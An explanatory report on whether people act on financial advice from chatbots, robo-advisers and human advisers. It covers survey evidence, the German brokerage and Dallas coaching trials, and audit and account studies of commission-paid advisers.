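# How people actually act on financial advice from AI and human advisers

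## How financial advice turns into an outcome

Financial advice is a recommendation about what a person should do with money, such as how much to save, which debt to pay off first, or which fund, loan or insurance policy to choose. Research on its effects mostly concerns three kinds of adviser. Human advisers include independent planners, bank staff and brokers; some charge a fee, some volunteer, and some earn commission on what the client buys. A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends or manages a portfolio by fixed rules, usually after a short questionnaire about the client's age, goals and tolerance for losses. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI model not built specifically to give financial advice.

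Chatbots are new to financial advice, and their makers are adding features that used to belong to specialised services. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American ChatGPT users link their bank and investment accounts (OpenAI, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). By November Claude had a similar feature, which *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares with OpenAI's.

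### From the question to the bank balance

For advice to change someone's finances, the person has to seek it, disclose enough about their situation, receive a recommendation, decide whether to accept it, carry it out and keep to it. If half of the remaining people drop out at each of four steps (seeking advice, accepting it, carrying it out and keeping to it), about 6 in 100 reach the end, however good the recommendation was. Their financial results still depend on prices, fees and events.

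Many people never ask for advice, and those with the most financial trouble are often the least likely to ask a professional. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup poll that sorted US adults by whether their finances support the life they want. Among people who had sought guidance in the past year, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" had used a professional adviser, compared with 14% of the "financially stressed". Part of the reason is that people don't know what is on offer. Fewer than one in six US bank customers know that their bank is introducing new advice and support, according to *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026), by the consumer research firm JD Power. But awareness is not enough. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026)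 reports that awareness in Canada runs as high as four in five customers, yet only 15% use their bank's tools for managing spending.

Disclosure is a particular problem for chatbots, because an answer can draw only on what the user has typed, uploaded or linked. Someone who mentions £5,000 in savings but leaves out a credit card balance at 25% interest will get advice suited to a person without that debt. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned an online survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that, of those who used AI for personal finance, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, but only 24% uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14% gave it ongoing access to accounts or data. Linking accounts helps, but the information can still be incomplete or misclassified. OpenAI's help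 page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, warns that a bank may share balances but not interest rates or due dates, and that ChatGPT may count transfers and reimbursements as spending.

The recommendation itself may be wrong. OpenAI's launch announcement includes a sample savings plan for a user with linked accounts, and the plan contains arithmetic errors. It shows about $1,620 spent on dining between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. A $450 cap would therefore save about $50 a month, but the plan lists $200. There are similar errors for shopping, transport and groceries, so the "total potential" saving of about $705 a month should be closer to $300 on the plan's own figures. The default model for these conversations was GPT‑5.5 Thinking, which scored 79 out of 100 on a personal finance benchmark that OpenAI built with expert graders, though such a score covers only the quality of the recommendation.

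The person then decides whether to follow the advice, and can go wrong as easily by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. In the FCA survey, most people who used AI while shopping for a financial product checked its answer against something else (62% to 80%, depending on the product). Checking helps only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Abdi (2026) reported in *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings* that around 80% of respondents in research by the financial services firm Zable did not feel confident verifying financial advice, and only 22% would look into whether commissions or sponsorship had influenced it.

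The three kinds of adviser differ most in how much they help carry out a decision. A robo-adviser that manages a portfolio places the trades itself, and a human adviser may fill in the forms. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can read linked accounts but cannot move money, make trades, open an account or change a retirement contribution. A user who decides to save more for retirement on ChatGPT's advice still has to find the right page on an employer's website and change the contribution.

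Keeping to a plan is harder to observe because it takes months or years. A user who set up the automatic $500 monthly transfer recommended in the sample plan above might well run short and cancel it. Other people sell a sound portfolio after the market falls. JD Power reports that 47% of US bank customers recall receiving advice from their bank, and finds "limited evidence that advice is driving sustained financial action".

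Even someone who follows every recommendation can end up no better off. Fees may cancel the gain, a well-chosen fund may perform badly for a decade, or the person may borrow elsewhere to fund extra pension saving. A study of only one account can miss that borrowing and count a transfer between accounts as an increase in wealth.

### How researchers measure the effect of advice

The standard measure for the deciding step is weight on advice:

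$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{initial choice}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial choice}}$$

Suppose someone plans to save 5% of income, an adviser recommends 15%, and the person settles on 8%. The person moved 3 of the 10 percentage points between the plan and the advice, so the weight is (8 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they followed it fully. The weight can also fall outside that range. For example, someone who reacts to the same advice by saving 4% has a weight of −0.1.

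The measure requires a recorded choice before the advice arrives, and it is undefined when the advice matches what the person already planned. When the two are nearly the same, a small change of mind can produce a very large number. An average of 0.3 can mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it and seven ignored it, a difference that matters for designing an advice service. A high weight is desirable only if the advice was good. Researchers who randomly assign two different recommendations can instead measure pass-through, the share of the difference between them that shows up in final choices. Comparing weights for human and machine advice of equal quality is one way to test for algorithm aversion, which is relying less on the machine, or algorithm appreciation, which is relying more on advice because it supposedly comes from a machine.

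To learn whether advice caused a change, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. Random assignment is the clearest way to find out. If people are offered advice at random, those with and without the offer should be alike on average in everything else, including income, motivation and financial knowledge. People who choose to use an adviser may differ from those who don't in any of these ways. In the Gallup figures above, for example, fulfilled people use advisers far more often, which may be because the advisers helped them or because they had the money to hire one. Kemp cautions against reading fulfilment as just a product of having an adviser.

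Take-up is the share of people offered advice who use it, and the intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered advice, counting those who never used it. Suppose a bank offers a free advice session to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and makes no offer to another 1,000. Two hundred people attend, so take-up is 20%. A year later, the customers who got the offer are saving £10 a month more on average than those who didn't, so the intention-to-treat effect is £10 a month. If the offer changed nothing for the 800 who stayed away, the 200 who attended account for the whole difference, and the average effect of attending is £10 / 0.2 = £50 a month. A bank deciding whether to send more invitations should use the £10 figure. The £50 is an estimate for the kind of customer who attends, and the other 800 might not have gained as much.

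Many studies judge investments by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility (how widely its returns swing). With a risk-free rate of 3%, a portfolio with an expected return of 7% and volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 4/16, or 0.25. One with an expected return of 5% and volatility of 5% has a ratio of 2/5, or 0.4. The second portfolio offers more return per unit of risk but a lower expected return, so a higher ratio doesn't determine which one suits a given person. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the owner should have paid off a credit card instead of investing.

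Studies also differ in what is at stake. In a hypothetical decision, participants say what they would do with imaginary money, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly. In an incentivised decision, their payment depends on what they choose, which gives them a reason to think, though the sums are usually small and the task usually takes less than an hour. Real-account decisions appear in the records of a bank, broker or pension scheme. Only these involve the person's own savings, paperwork and the chance to change course six months later, so finding that people give advice a large weight in a hypothetical task supports at best a guess about the later steps.

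### How many people ask AI about money

*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, conducted between 20 March and 6 April 2026. Three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used an AI tool, or about 13 or 14% of all adults. Fortune's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), wrongly applies the share of guidance-seekers to all Americans. JD Power, by contrast, found that 53% of US bank customers had turned to AI for financial advice in the past three months. In the UK, the FCA put current use of AI for at least one personal finance task at 16%.

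Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between the two American figures. JD Power's 53% covers anyone who asked AI at least once, and the topics included general financial education, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed*. Gallup listed AI as one source among many, alongside "internet research", which 73% of guidance-seekers had used. Some people who read an AI-written search summary may have counted it as internet research. The time periods can't explain the gap, because Gallup asked about a whole year and JD Power about three months, which by itself should make Gallup's figure higher.

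JD Power's polling shows how much wording can matter. In a summary of its July 2025 survey, JD Power (2025) reported that 51% of US consumers had used an AI tool to get "financial advice or information". The survey question asked only whether people use AI tools to find information or answer questions, and didn't mention money. In September, when JD Power reported where consumers go for advice and information, 14% said they used AI tools or chatbots. Comparing that figure with the July summary would suggest that use fell by nearly three-quarters over the summer. The rise in TD Bank's survey from 10% of consumers in 2025 to 55% in 2026 calls for similar caution. Customer Experience Dive (2026) describes the first group as using AI to help manage their finances and the second as using it to aid financial management decisions.

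Reported AI use also depends on who is surveyed. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial guidance-seekers in the Gallup study had used AI, against 7% of baby boomers. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* describes a separate survey, from July 2026, of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing. The headline of Marchant (2026), *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice*, is based on 29% of the 5% of respondents who had looked for pension advice, or about 1.5% of the sample.

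Surveys that ask about help with a particular task or decision give fairly similar figures. OneFamily's *One in four Gen Z using AI to make sense of money* (2026) found that 13% of UK adults have used a chatbot to support a financial decision, close to the FCA's 16% and the 13 or 14% implied by Gallup. About one adult in seven seems a fair estimate for that kind of use in spring 2026, and many more have asked a chatbot a money question at some point. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar topics.

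Americans trust AI on money far less than they trust human advisers. In the Gallup study, 79% of Americans had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, while no more than three in ten had that much confidence in AI and only 3% had a great deal. Trust was higher among young investors in the FCA survey, 56% of whom trusted AI tools. Some of that trust comes from a false belief, since 44% thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and general-purpose chatbots are not.

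### Why "I acted on it and it helped" is weak evidence

JD Power found that 73% of Canadians who used AI for financial advice said they had acted on it. In the FCA survey, only 14% to 25% of people who used AI while shopping for a given product ticked "I followed the AI's suggestion". The surveys covered different groups and used different wording. "Acting on" advice can mean cancelling a streaming subscription, reading further or moving a pension, and neither survey used account records to confirm what people did. JD Power also notes that customers act on their bank's advice at a similar rate, so the 73% may partly reflect how people answer this sort of question.

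Claimed benefits are also hard to verify. *Half of UK adults now use AI for financial advice, study finds* gives an average saving of £399 a year, as reported by users of AI-assisted money management. To work out their saving, respondents have to compare what they remember spending with what they would have spent without the chatbot, and hardly anyone can estimate the second amount. People often start asking about budgets just when they have decided to spend less, and many of them would have cut back anyway. The average may also leave out people who tried a chatbot, got nothing from it and forgot about it.

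Reports of harm have the same weakness. In a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% of US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (PBS News, *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt*, 2026). Some may have had terrible advice, while others may have bought a reasonable fund the month before the market fell, and their answers don't show which.

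More specific survey questions give better evidence. JD Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers' Auto and Home Insurance* (2026) reports that 37% of insurance customers who used AI changed their policy as a result. An insurer's records could confirm that a customer changed policy, but not that the chatbot caused the change. A customer who moved to a cheaper policy with less cover might also report a saving for years before making a claim.

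## Two trials of free human advice, in Germany and in Dallas

Two trials tested free advice from people with nothing to sell. One followed the brokerage accounts of German investors, and the other the credit records of low-income applicants to a coaching programme in Dallas. Neither found much improvement on average. The Germans mostly turned the advice down or ignored it, while most of the Dallas applicants who got a place worked with a coach.

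### The German brokerage trial

In 2009 a large German online brokerage offered investment advice for the first time. It picked about 8,000 active clients at random from several hundred thousand, emailed them, and phoned those who didn't reply. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports what these clients then did.

An adviser agreed a level of risk with the client, and a commercial portfolio optimiser then produced a portfolio to match. Such software calculates the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given volatility, which usually means spreading money across many holdings that don't rise and fall together. The service was free for about six months, and the adviser earned nothing extra from trades or particular products, which removed the usual reason for biased advice.

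These clients had plenty of room to improve. In an article for the Goethe University magazine Forschung Frankfurt (2011), the researchers estimated that the clients' past returns were about 6% a year below the market after adjusting for risk. The clients held an average of 53% of their portfolios in individual shares and 30% in funds of all kinds, while the recommended portfolios had 27% in individual shares and 67% in funds.

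Only about 5% of clients accepted the free advice. In *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, LeCompte cites a 2010 draft of the paper for the exact count, 385 of 8,195. Those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated, and had been with the broker longer. The clients who most needed help were the least likely to take it, since those who accepted already had better past results.

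The researchers compared the recommended changes with the trades each client made afterwards. On average, clients carried out less than 20% of the recommendations, and nobody carried out all of them. The researchers' accounts differ slightly on how many clients followed any of the advice. Hackethal and Inderst (2015) report in *Financial Advice and Retail Investors* that 220 of roughly 400 implemented some of it, but according to the research team's earlier report, *Good Financial Advice* (2011), a majority followed none. More than a third went against the advice, buying securities the adviser hadn't recommended and selling ones the adviser had told them to keep.

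Some of that apparent defiance may have been ordinary trading. Before the offer, these clients replaced about 70% of their portfolios every year, so some of their later trades would have gone against the advice even if they had never read it. Likewise, some trades that matched the advice would have happened anyway.

### The effect of the offer and the results of those who followed

The advice appears to have been good. According to LeCompte, the recommended portfolios would have returned 24.8% over the months to March 2010, against 21.2% for the portfolios clients held before the offer, with a volatility of 9.6% rather than 15.0%. The higher return may have been luck, because share prices were rebounding from the 2008 crash, but lower volatility is an expected result of better diversification.

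Of the clients offered advice, 4.7% accepted, and the completion rate among them was below 20%. If the clients who declined would have received similar recommendations, less than 1% of the possible changes took place.

The results are much more encouraging for clients who followed the advice. *Good Financial Advice* reports that portfolio efficiency improved for the average client in this group, and improved most for the least sophisticated. However, these clients chose both to accept the offer and to follow the advice. The random draw makes the 5% take-up rate representative of the broker's active clients, but it doesn't make those who accepted similar to those who declined.

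A made-up example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose that avoidable risk, the part that better diversification would remove, is 30% of total risk for clients who decline the advice and 22% for those who accept it. Six months later, the figures are 30% and 20%. Comparing the two groups only at the end would attribute a reduction of 10 percentage points to the advice, although 8 points of that gap already existed. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much each group changed. In this example, it gives a reduction of 2 points.

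Even the 2 points may be an overestimate. An investor who has just decided to stop picking shares is more likely to accept free advice and would probably have diversified without it. The larger gains for unsophisticated clients are also hard to interpret, because unusually bad portfolios tend to improve somewhat even without advice.

Comparing a client's actual portfolio with the one the adviser recommended avoids this problem, since both belong to the same person. It shows what following the advice fully could have achieved if the client then left the new portfolio alone, which is a big assumption. Hackethal and Inderst's *How to Make the Market for Financial Advice Work* (2012) describes a separate study of investors who switched from individual shares and actively managed funds to index-linked funds. They gained from diversification but lost the whole gain through badly timed trades.

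Self-selection can also hide poor results. Hackethal and Inderst report an analysis by Karabulut of clients at a German bank with branches. In a simple comparison, advised clients had Sharpe ratios 0.16 lower than other clients. Karabulut then corrected for who seeks advice by using the density of local branches, which affects how easily people can see an adviser, and the gap grew to 0.87. The correction works only if branch density is otherwise unrelated to how well people invest, which is doubtful if cities have both more branches and different kinds of investor.

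### The Dallas coaching trial

Catholic Charities Dallas runs a free year-long coaching programme for people on low incomes. Clients agree to meet a coach every month and to report on their progress in between. The coach helps them draw up a spending plan from their income, savings and credit report, then keeps in touch by phone, text or email. The programme also includes help with finding work, housing counselling and, for some clients, money for rent or matched savings. Skimmyhorn and Turner (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching*, tested the whole programme, so they can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the other services and money.

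The charity had more applicants than places. Between November 2020 and March 2024 it randomly gave half of 634 applicants access to the programme, while the other half could use only its other services. Four in five applicants were women, average household income was below $25,000, and fewer than 30% had any savings.

Take-up was far higher in Dallas than in Germany. About two-thirds of those with access worked with a financial coach, compared with 1.3% of the control group. But among people with access who enrolled in any part of the programme, 48% worked with a coach for at least six months and only 16% for at least nine.

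The credit outcomes come from the 397 people with a credit record in every quarter from a year before applying to a year after. The survey outcomes come from 351 people who answered questions after roughly 12 months. The effects below are for people who took up coaching because they won a place.

| Outcome after about a year | Control group | Estimated effect of coaching | Approximate 95% range |
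|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594.5 | +5.7 points | −10 to +22 points |
| Debt held by collection agencies | $2,934 | −$441 | −$1,300 to +$420 |
| Has any savings (survey) | 27.9% | +12.1 percentage points | −0.4 to +25 points |
| Uses a budget (survey) | about 44% | +16 percentage points | +2.5 to +29 points |

The ranges for debt, savings and budgeting follow from the reported p-values. The corresponding intention-to-treat effects on the credit measures were a 3.8-point rise in the credit score and a $295 fall in collections debt.

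Skimmyhorn and Turner describe both credit results as null, but the credit score result is more informative. It rules out an average gain of more than about 22 points, and even that gain would not lift the typical client from the mid-590s to 650, which counts as a prime score. The debt estimate is much less precise, and coaching may have done anything from cutting collections debt by a third to raising it slightly.

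The survey provides some evidence that clients took the advice. They were more likely than the control group to use a budget, and there is weaker evidence that they did somewhat better on financial knowledge. They were also 21% more likely to have taken out an expensive small loan, though that difference could easily be due to chance. These results are all self-reported, and only 59% of the treatment group and 52% of the control group responded. People who had spent months discussing budgets with a coach may also have been more inclined to say they used one.

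Access to the programme raised earnings by an estimated $856 a quarter, which would matter more to these households than anything in the table. The estimate comes from 207 people, and the treatment group had started to earn more two quarters before anyone was assigned, although the analysis adjusts for past earnings. If the gain is real, it seems more likely to have come from the employment coaching than from the financial advice.

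Effects on collections debt tended to be larger for younger, less educated and Black clients, and for those who started with low credit scores or large debts. This may be partly because the same percentage cut saves more money on a larger debt. In the control group, people who began with below-median credit scores owed collectors $4,365 on average, against $1,359 for the rest. A 15% cut for everyone would save the first group about $650 per person and the second about $200.

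Only one of the 16 subgroups, people who already had above-average financial well-being, showed a statistically significant gain in credit scores, of 26 points. Testing 16 groups at the usual 5% threshold produces about one such result by chance, so this one is a weak basis for deciding whom to coach.

### Why people didn't respond more

The German clients were already replacing most of their holdings each year, so they weren't inert in the ordinary sense. But they may have disliked the work of following the advice in full, which meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio through a long list of trades. *Good Financial Advice* suggests that making the changes easier to carry out might have helped. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because every client faced the same procedure. Effort also can't explain why 95% declined a free conversation.

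The choice of broker probably explains part of the low take-up. Everyone in the trial had opened an account with a firm that offered no advice, and most had presumably done so because they wanted to invest on their own. A bank whose customers already visit branches might have much higher take-up. The timing was also poor, because the trial came soon after a crash that had damaged confidence in financial firms.

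Distrust is a natural explanation after such a crash. In *Trust and Financial Advice*, Burke and Hung found that people with more financial trust were more likely to use and seek advice, though good experiences with an adviser could also create trust. They also cite a 2007 American survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they would follow advice only if it agreed with their own ideas. Such people would have been unlikely to follow a recommendation to replace three-quarters of their portfolio.

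Clients are also more likely to follow advice from someone who resembles them in some ways. *Birds of a Feather* (Stolper and Walter, 2019) used records of nearly 2,400 meetings between clients and advisers. Men were more likely to follow an adviser of the same sex and a similar age, and women were more likely to follow one who shared their marital and parental status. The effect was weaker when the information gap between client and adviser was smaller. This fits the idea that clients who can't judge the advice decide whether to follow it based on who the adviser is. But an adviser with young children may also give better advice to another parent, in which case following it more often would be sensible.

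People may also ignore advice they didn't ask for. In *Asking For Help*, Hung and Yoong (2012) tested this with 2,070 members of an American survey panel, who divided an imaginary portfolio among six funds. A fifth got no advice, two-fifths got advice automatically, and two-fifths could choose whether to see it. The advice was to put between 40% and 95% in shares and not to hold everything in one type of asset.

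Automatic advice had no significant effect on people's portfolios. In the group given a choice, 65% asked for the advice, and the group as a whole was less likely than the control group to hold too little in shares or to put everything in one type of asset. Self-selection can't account for this difference, because the comparison includes the 35% who declined. It also can't easily explain why automatic advice did worse, because random assignment should have put just as many people who wanted advice in the automatic-advice group. Being asked to choose may itself make people pay attention.

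This result is limited evidence. A significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the two groups differed. The money was also imaginary, and Hung and Yoong counted as mistakes the same things the advice had told people to avoid.

Still, the experiment helps interpret the trials. The German offer was unsolicited, which may have kept take-up low, but the 5% who accepted chose to get advice, and most of them still ignored most of it. In Dallas everyone had applied for coaching, so unwanted advice is a poor explanation for the results there. Lack of money seems a better one, since a household living on $25,000 a year can follow a budget and still have nothing left to pay debt collectors.

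Who takes advice also depends on the setting. In Hung and Yoong's experiment, the people who asked for advice had lower financial literacy than those who declined it, whereas the German clients who accepted advice were more sophisticated than the rest. Hung and Yoong also found that Americans whose workplace pension plans had lost money in 2008 were more likely to have consulted an adviser. Comparing advised and unadvised savers that year could therefore have made it look as if advisers had caused the losses that led people to consult them. Because the bias can run in either direction, no standard correction for self-selection will work in every setting.

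### Paid advice and longer relationships

Both trials tested free advice, but Hung and Yoong cite laboratory work by Gino in which people were more receptive to advice they had paid for. A fee would probably have reduced take-up in both trials, but the remaining clients might have followed a larger share of the advice.

Meyer, Uhr and colleagues (2023), in *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees*, followed 699 clients of a German brokerage who switched from paying for fund advice through commissions to paying a percentage of their portfolio. Compared with similar clients who kept the old arrangement, the switchers asked for more advice, diversified better and earned higher returns. But they had chosen to switch, and clients who plan to take advice more seriously have good reason to choose a fee that doesn't rise with each trade. Matching the two groups on recorded characteristics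 can't remove that difference in intentions.

The trials were also short. The German researchers had at most ten months of data after the offer, and Skimmyhorn and Turner's credit results stop four quarters after application. Some of an adviser's value may appear only once in many years, for example when the adviser talks a frightened client out of selling after a crash. The German trial could not measure that because it began in May 2009, when prices were already recovering. Credit files also contain no savings or pension balances, so they would not show an emergency fund that someone built up while their debts stayed the same.

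## Advisers paid by commission: what they recommend and what it costs

The advisers in the German and Dallas trials had nothing to sell. Many other advisers charge nothing for the meeting and earn their money when the client buys something. Their advice is conflicted, meaning that they earn more if the client chooses one option over another. The term would also fit advice from a chatbot whose owner profits from the sale. A typical case is the choice between an actively managed fund, whose manager picks investments to try to beat the market, and an index fund, which copies a market index at low cost. If the active fund pays the adviser 1% a year and the index fund pays nothing, the adviser earns less by recommending the index fund.

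Account records rarely show whether an adviser gave bad advice, because they leave out what the client said in the meeting. Researchers can avoid this problem with an audit study, in which they train people to pose as clients, give them scripted finances and record what advisers recommend.

### Undercover clients in Boston

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) is the best-known audit. An earlier draft (Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar, 2010) gives detailed results for 284 visits in the Boston area between April and August 2008, when the financial crisis forced the researchers to stop early. Schoar later told the magazine Institutional Investor that the study covered about 680 visits in Boston and New York, and that another 450 in 2014 and 2015 supported the same conclusions. The figures below are for Boston only.

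The undercover clients, or auditors, were college-educated people in their thirties and forties with $50,000 or $100,000 to invest for retirement. Most of the advisers worked for banks or retail investment firms and earned commission. Each auditor presented one of four portfolios.

| What the client held | Visits | What would pay the adviser | How advisers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in one industry that had just done well, the rest in index funds and bonds | 103 | More trading of the same kind | Encouraged it more than the other strategies |
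| 30% in the employer's shares, the rest in index funds and bonds | 62 | Selling the shares and buying funds | Rarely encouraged it, but didn't clearly oppose it |
| Low-fee index funds and bonds | 49 | Switching to active funds | Often praised it, then advised a change |
| A certificate of deposit (a fixed-term bank deposit) | 70 | Almost any purchase | Recommended mainly active funds |

Advisers recommended active funds in 142 of the 284 visits and index funds in 21. They encouraged only 27 of 206 clients to put more money into an existing strategy, and return-chasers were 28 percentage points more likely than index investors to get this encouragement. These figures imply that advisers encouraged roughly a quarter of the return-chasers and almost none of the index investors.

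The clients with index funds already had close to a textbook portfolio, apart from too few foreign shares. Advisers were about 20 percentage points more likely to react warmly at first to this portfolio than to the return-chasing one, but they were then 40 points more likely to advise against putting more money into it. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain this, since many of the advisers seem to have recognised a good portfolio before recommending a change.

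The employer-share portfolio tested whether advisers correct a mistake when doing so costs them nothing. Selling the shares would have reduced the client's risk and earned the adviser a commission. Advisers were less likely to encourage holding employer shares than chasing returns, but not significantly more likely to oppose it. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that advisers avoided criticising the client's employer for fear of losing the client's trust. In the interview, Schoar gives a more favourable account, saying that brokers moved these clients towards diversification.

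An adviser can correct a problem in a client's portfolio and still leave the client little better off. Using typical figures for risk and return, the draft estimates that holding 30% of a portfolio in one company's shares costs about 1.3% a year in lost return for the same risk. It puts the extra cost of active funds at about 1% a year. If an adviser fixes the first problem by moving the whole portfolio into active funds, the client therefore loses most of the gain to the extra cost.

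After 200 of the 284 visits, the auditor said they would go back to the adviser with their own money. These auditors had taken a short course on investing and passed a test, so ordinary clients would probably find it at least as hard to spot poor advice. Advisers mentioned fees unprompted in more than half the visits, but often to play them down, for example by describing a 2% fee as close to the industry average.

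In 84 visits, the adviser refused to give specific advice until the client moved money to the firm, so the study doesn't show what those advisers would have recommended. It also doesn't show how many real clients would have followed the advice.

### Hong Kong and the treatment of women

Utpal Bhattacharya, who also worked on the German brokerage trial, later ran a similar audit in Hong Kong. In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues report 463 visits to 65 local firms in 2018 and 2019. They left out multinational firms, as well as banks that advise only their own customers.

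Auditors followed scripts that signalled high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and a plan to retire in Hong Kong or possibly abroad. A man and a woman with the same script should have received the same advice.

The researchers counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in single companies, and as home-biased if every recommended product was local. Both expose the client to risk that brings no extra expected return, so they are poor advice even for someone who enjoys taking risks. Of all visits, 38% ended in undiversified advice and 39% in home-biased advice. These rates are conservative because the researchers counted the 30% of visits without a specific recommendation as "not bad".

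Hong Kong has two kinds of advisory firm with different incentives. Securities firms trade on the stock exchange themselves and keep the whole commission when a client buys shares. Financial planning firms have to share the commission with a broker and earn more from annual fees and other products. As one would expect from these incentives, securities firms gave undiversified advice in 41% of visits, compared with 25% for planning firms.

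The planning firms gave better advice on average, but they gave women worse advice than men. Women received undiversified advice in 36.8% of visits and men in 13.5%. Women received home-biased advice in 44.7% of visits and men in 24.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Women who came across as confident, willing to take risks or committed to Hong Kong were especially likely to get poor advice. At securities firms, 42.6% of women and 39.3% of men received undiversified advice, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

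Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a model of how bad an adviser is willing to let the advice become:

$$\text{payoff} = [f + m(\gamma)]\,\theta - C(\gamma)$$

Here γ measures how bad the advice is, with 0 as the best. The adviser earns a fixed fee f and a commission m(γ) that rises as the advice gets worse. θ is the chance that the client stays, and C(γ) is the cost to the adviser of giving bad advice, such as a penalty or a guilty conscience. The adviser lets the advice get worse until the extra commission, weighted by the chance of keeping the client, equals the extra cost:

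$$m'(\gamma)\,\theta = C'(\gamma)$$

Suppose an adviser earns $100 more commission for each step down in the quality of advice, and that advice γ steps down costs the adviser $10 × γ². With a 60% chance of keeping the client, the adviser stops at γ = 3, where the expected commission from a further step (100 × 0.6) equals the added cost (20 × 3). If the adviser thinks the client knows less about finance and is 80% likely to stay, the adviser goes to γ = 4. An adviser who believes that women know less will therefore give them worse advice, even without disliking them. The model assumes that securities firms attract men and women with similar knowledge, while planning firms attract clients with little knowledge, more of them women than men. That would explain why only the planning firms treated the sexes differently, since prejudice should have shown up at both kinds of firm.

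The evidence for this last step is weak. Only 75 visits were to planning firms, and the gap there comes from 14 of 38 women and 5 of 37 men. A rough calculation that treats each visit as independent puts the difference between the two firms' gender gaps at 20 points, with a 95% range from about −1 to 41. The men and women differed in other ways too. All the women were married and fewer of them had ever traded shares, although the main analysis adjusts for trading experience.

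Other studies found that advisers treat women differently. Advisers in Boston were less likely to ask women about their income or workplace pension, which they need to know to tailor a plan. They were also less likely to recommend active funds to women, which may have saved those women money. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite research on about 27,000 meetings at a German bank, whose advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own expensive funds to women than to men. Women with more financial knowledge were more likely to refuse the recommendation.

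### What one percentage point costs

A fee of one percentage point sounds small because people compare it with the sum invested. A better comparison is with the return. Suppose someone invests $100,000 for 30 years without adding to it:

$$100{,}000 \times 1.06^{30} \approx \$574{,}000 \qquad 100{,}000 \times 1.05^{30} \approx \$432{,}000$$

The investor who earns 5% instead of 6% ends up with $142,000 less, a loss of 25% of the final sum and 30% of the growth they would have had at 6%. Over 15 years, the loss is about 13% of the final sum. This calculation assumes that the more expensive investment does no better before fees, which needs to be checked against data from real accounts.

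### Brokers in Oregon's university pension plan

The most useful account data come from a pension plan for university employees in Oregon. *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) compares the investments of people who used brokers with an estimate of how the same people would have invested on their own.

Until October 2007, new members could choose a provider whose brokers gave face-to-face advice, or pick their own funds from another provider's menu. In November 2007, the plan closed the broker option to new members and added a provider whose default was a target-date fund. This type of fund holds shares and bonds and reduces the proportion of shares as the saver approaches retirement, so the saver needs to choose only one fund.

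According to a draft of the same paper, Chalmers and Reuter (2018), broker clients earned an average of 1.85% a year after fees between 1999 and 2009. Target-date funds matched to their ages would have earned 4.83%. Brokers' fees account for 0.90 points of the 2.98-point difference. Some of the rest was luck, because the target-date funds held less in shares early in the period and more towards the end. After adjusting for exposure to shares, bonds and other market factors, Chalmers and Reuter put the gap at about 2.1 points, roughly half of it from broker fees.

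To test whether these clients would otherwise have bought target-date funds, the researchers used age, salary, education and similar characteristics to predict who would want a broker. Once brokers were unavailable, 47.5% of the new members most likely to want one chose a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of those least likely to. This supports the comparison with target-date funds for about half of the likely broker clients.

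A second test avoids the assumption. Among people likely to use a broker, it compares those who joined shortly before the change with those who joined shortly after. Those without access to brokers had higher and less variable Sharpe ratios, even when the researchers excluded anyone in a target-date fund. But the test covers only 2009 returns, and a portfolio that did well in that year's recovery might not do well in general.

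Broker clients evidently acted on the advice. No more than 2% of them left all their contributions in their provider's default investment, and funds that paid brokers more attracted more of the clients' money. The clients were also financially literate, with 90% answering all four standard financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 93% of people who chose their own funds.

### Advised and independent trades at a Swiss bank

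In *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017) used records of when clients of a large Swiss bank spoke to their advisers. They compared advised trades with trades the same client made alone, which controls for any lasting difference between people who use advisers and people who don't.

Share trades made on advice did worse than the client's own trades, and worst when the adviser had contacted the client first. Advisers did help clients diversify better and become more willing to sell losing shares, but these benefits were too small to make up for the poor share recommendations.

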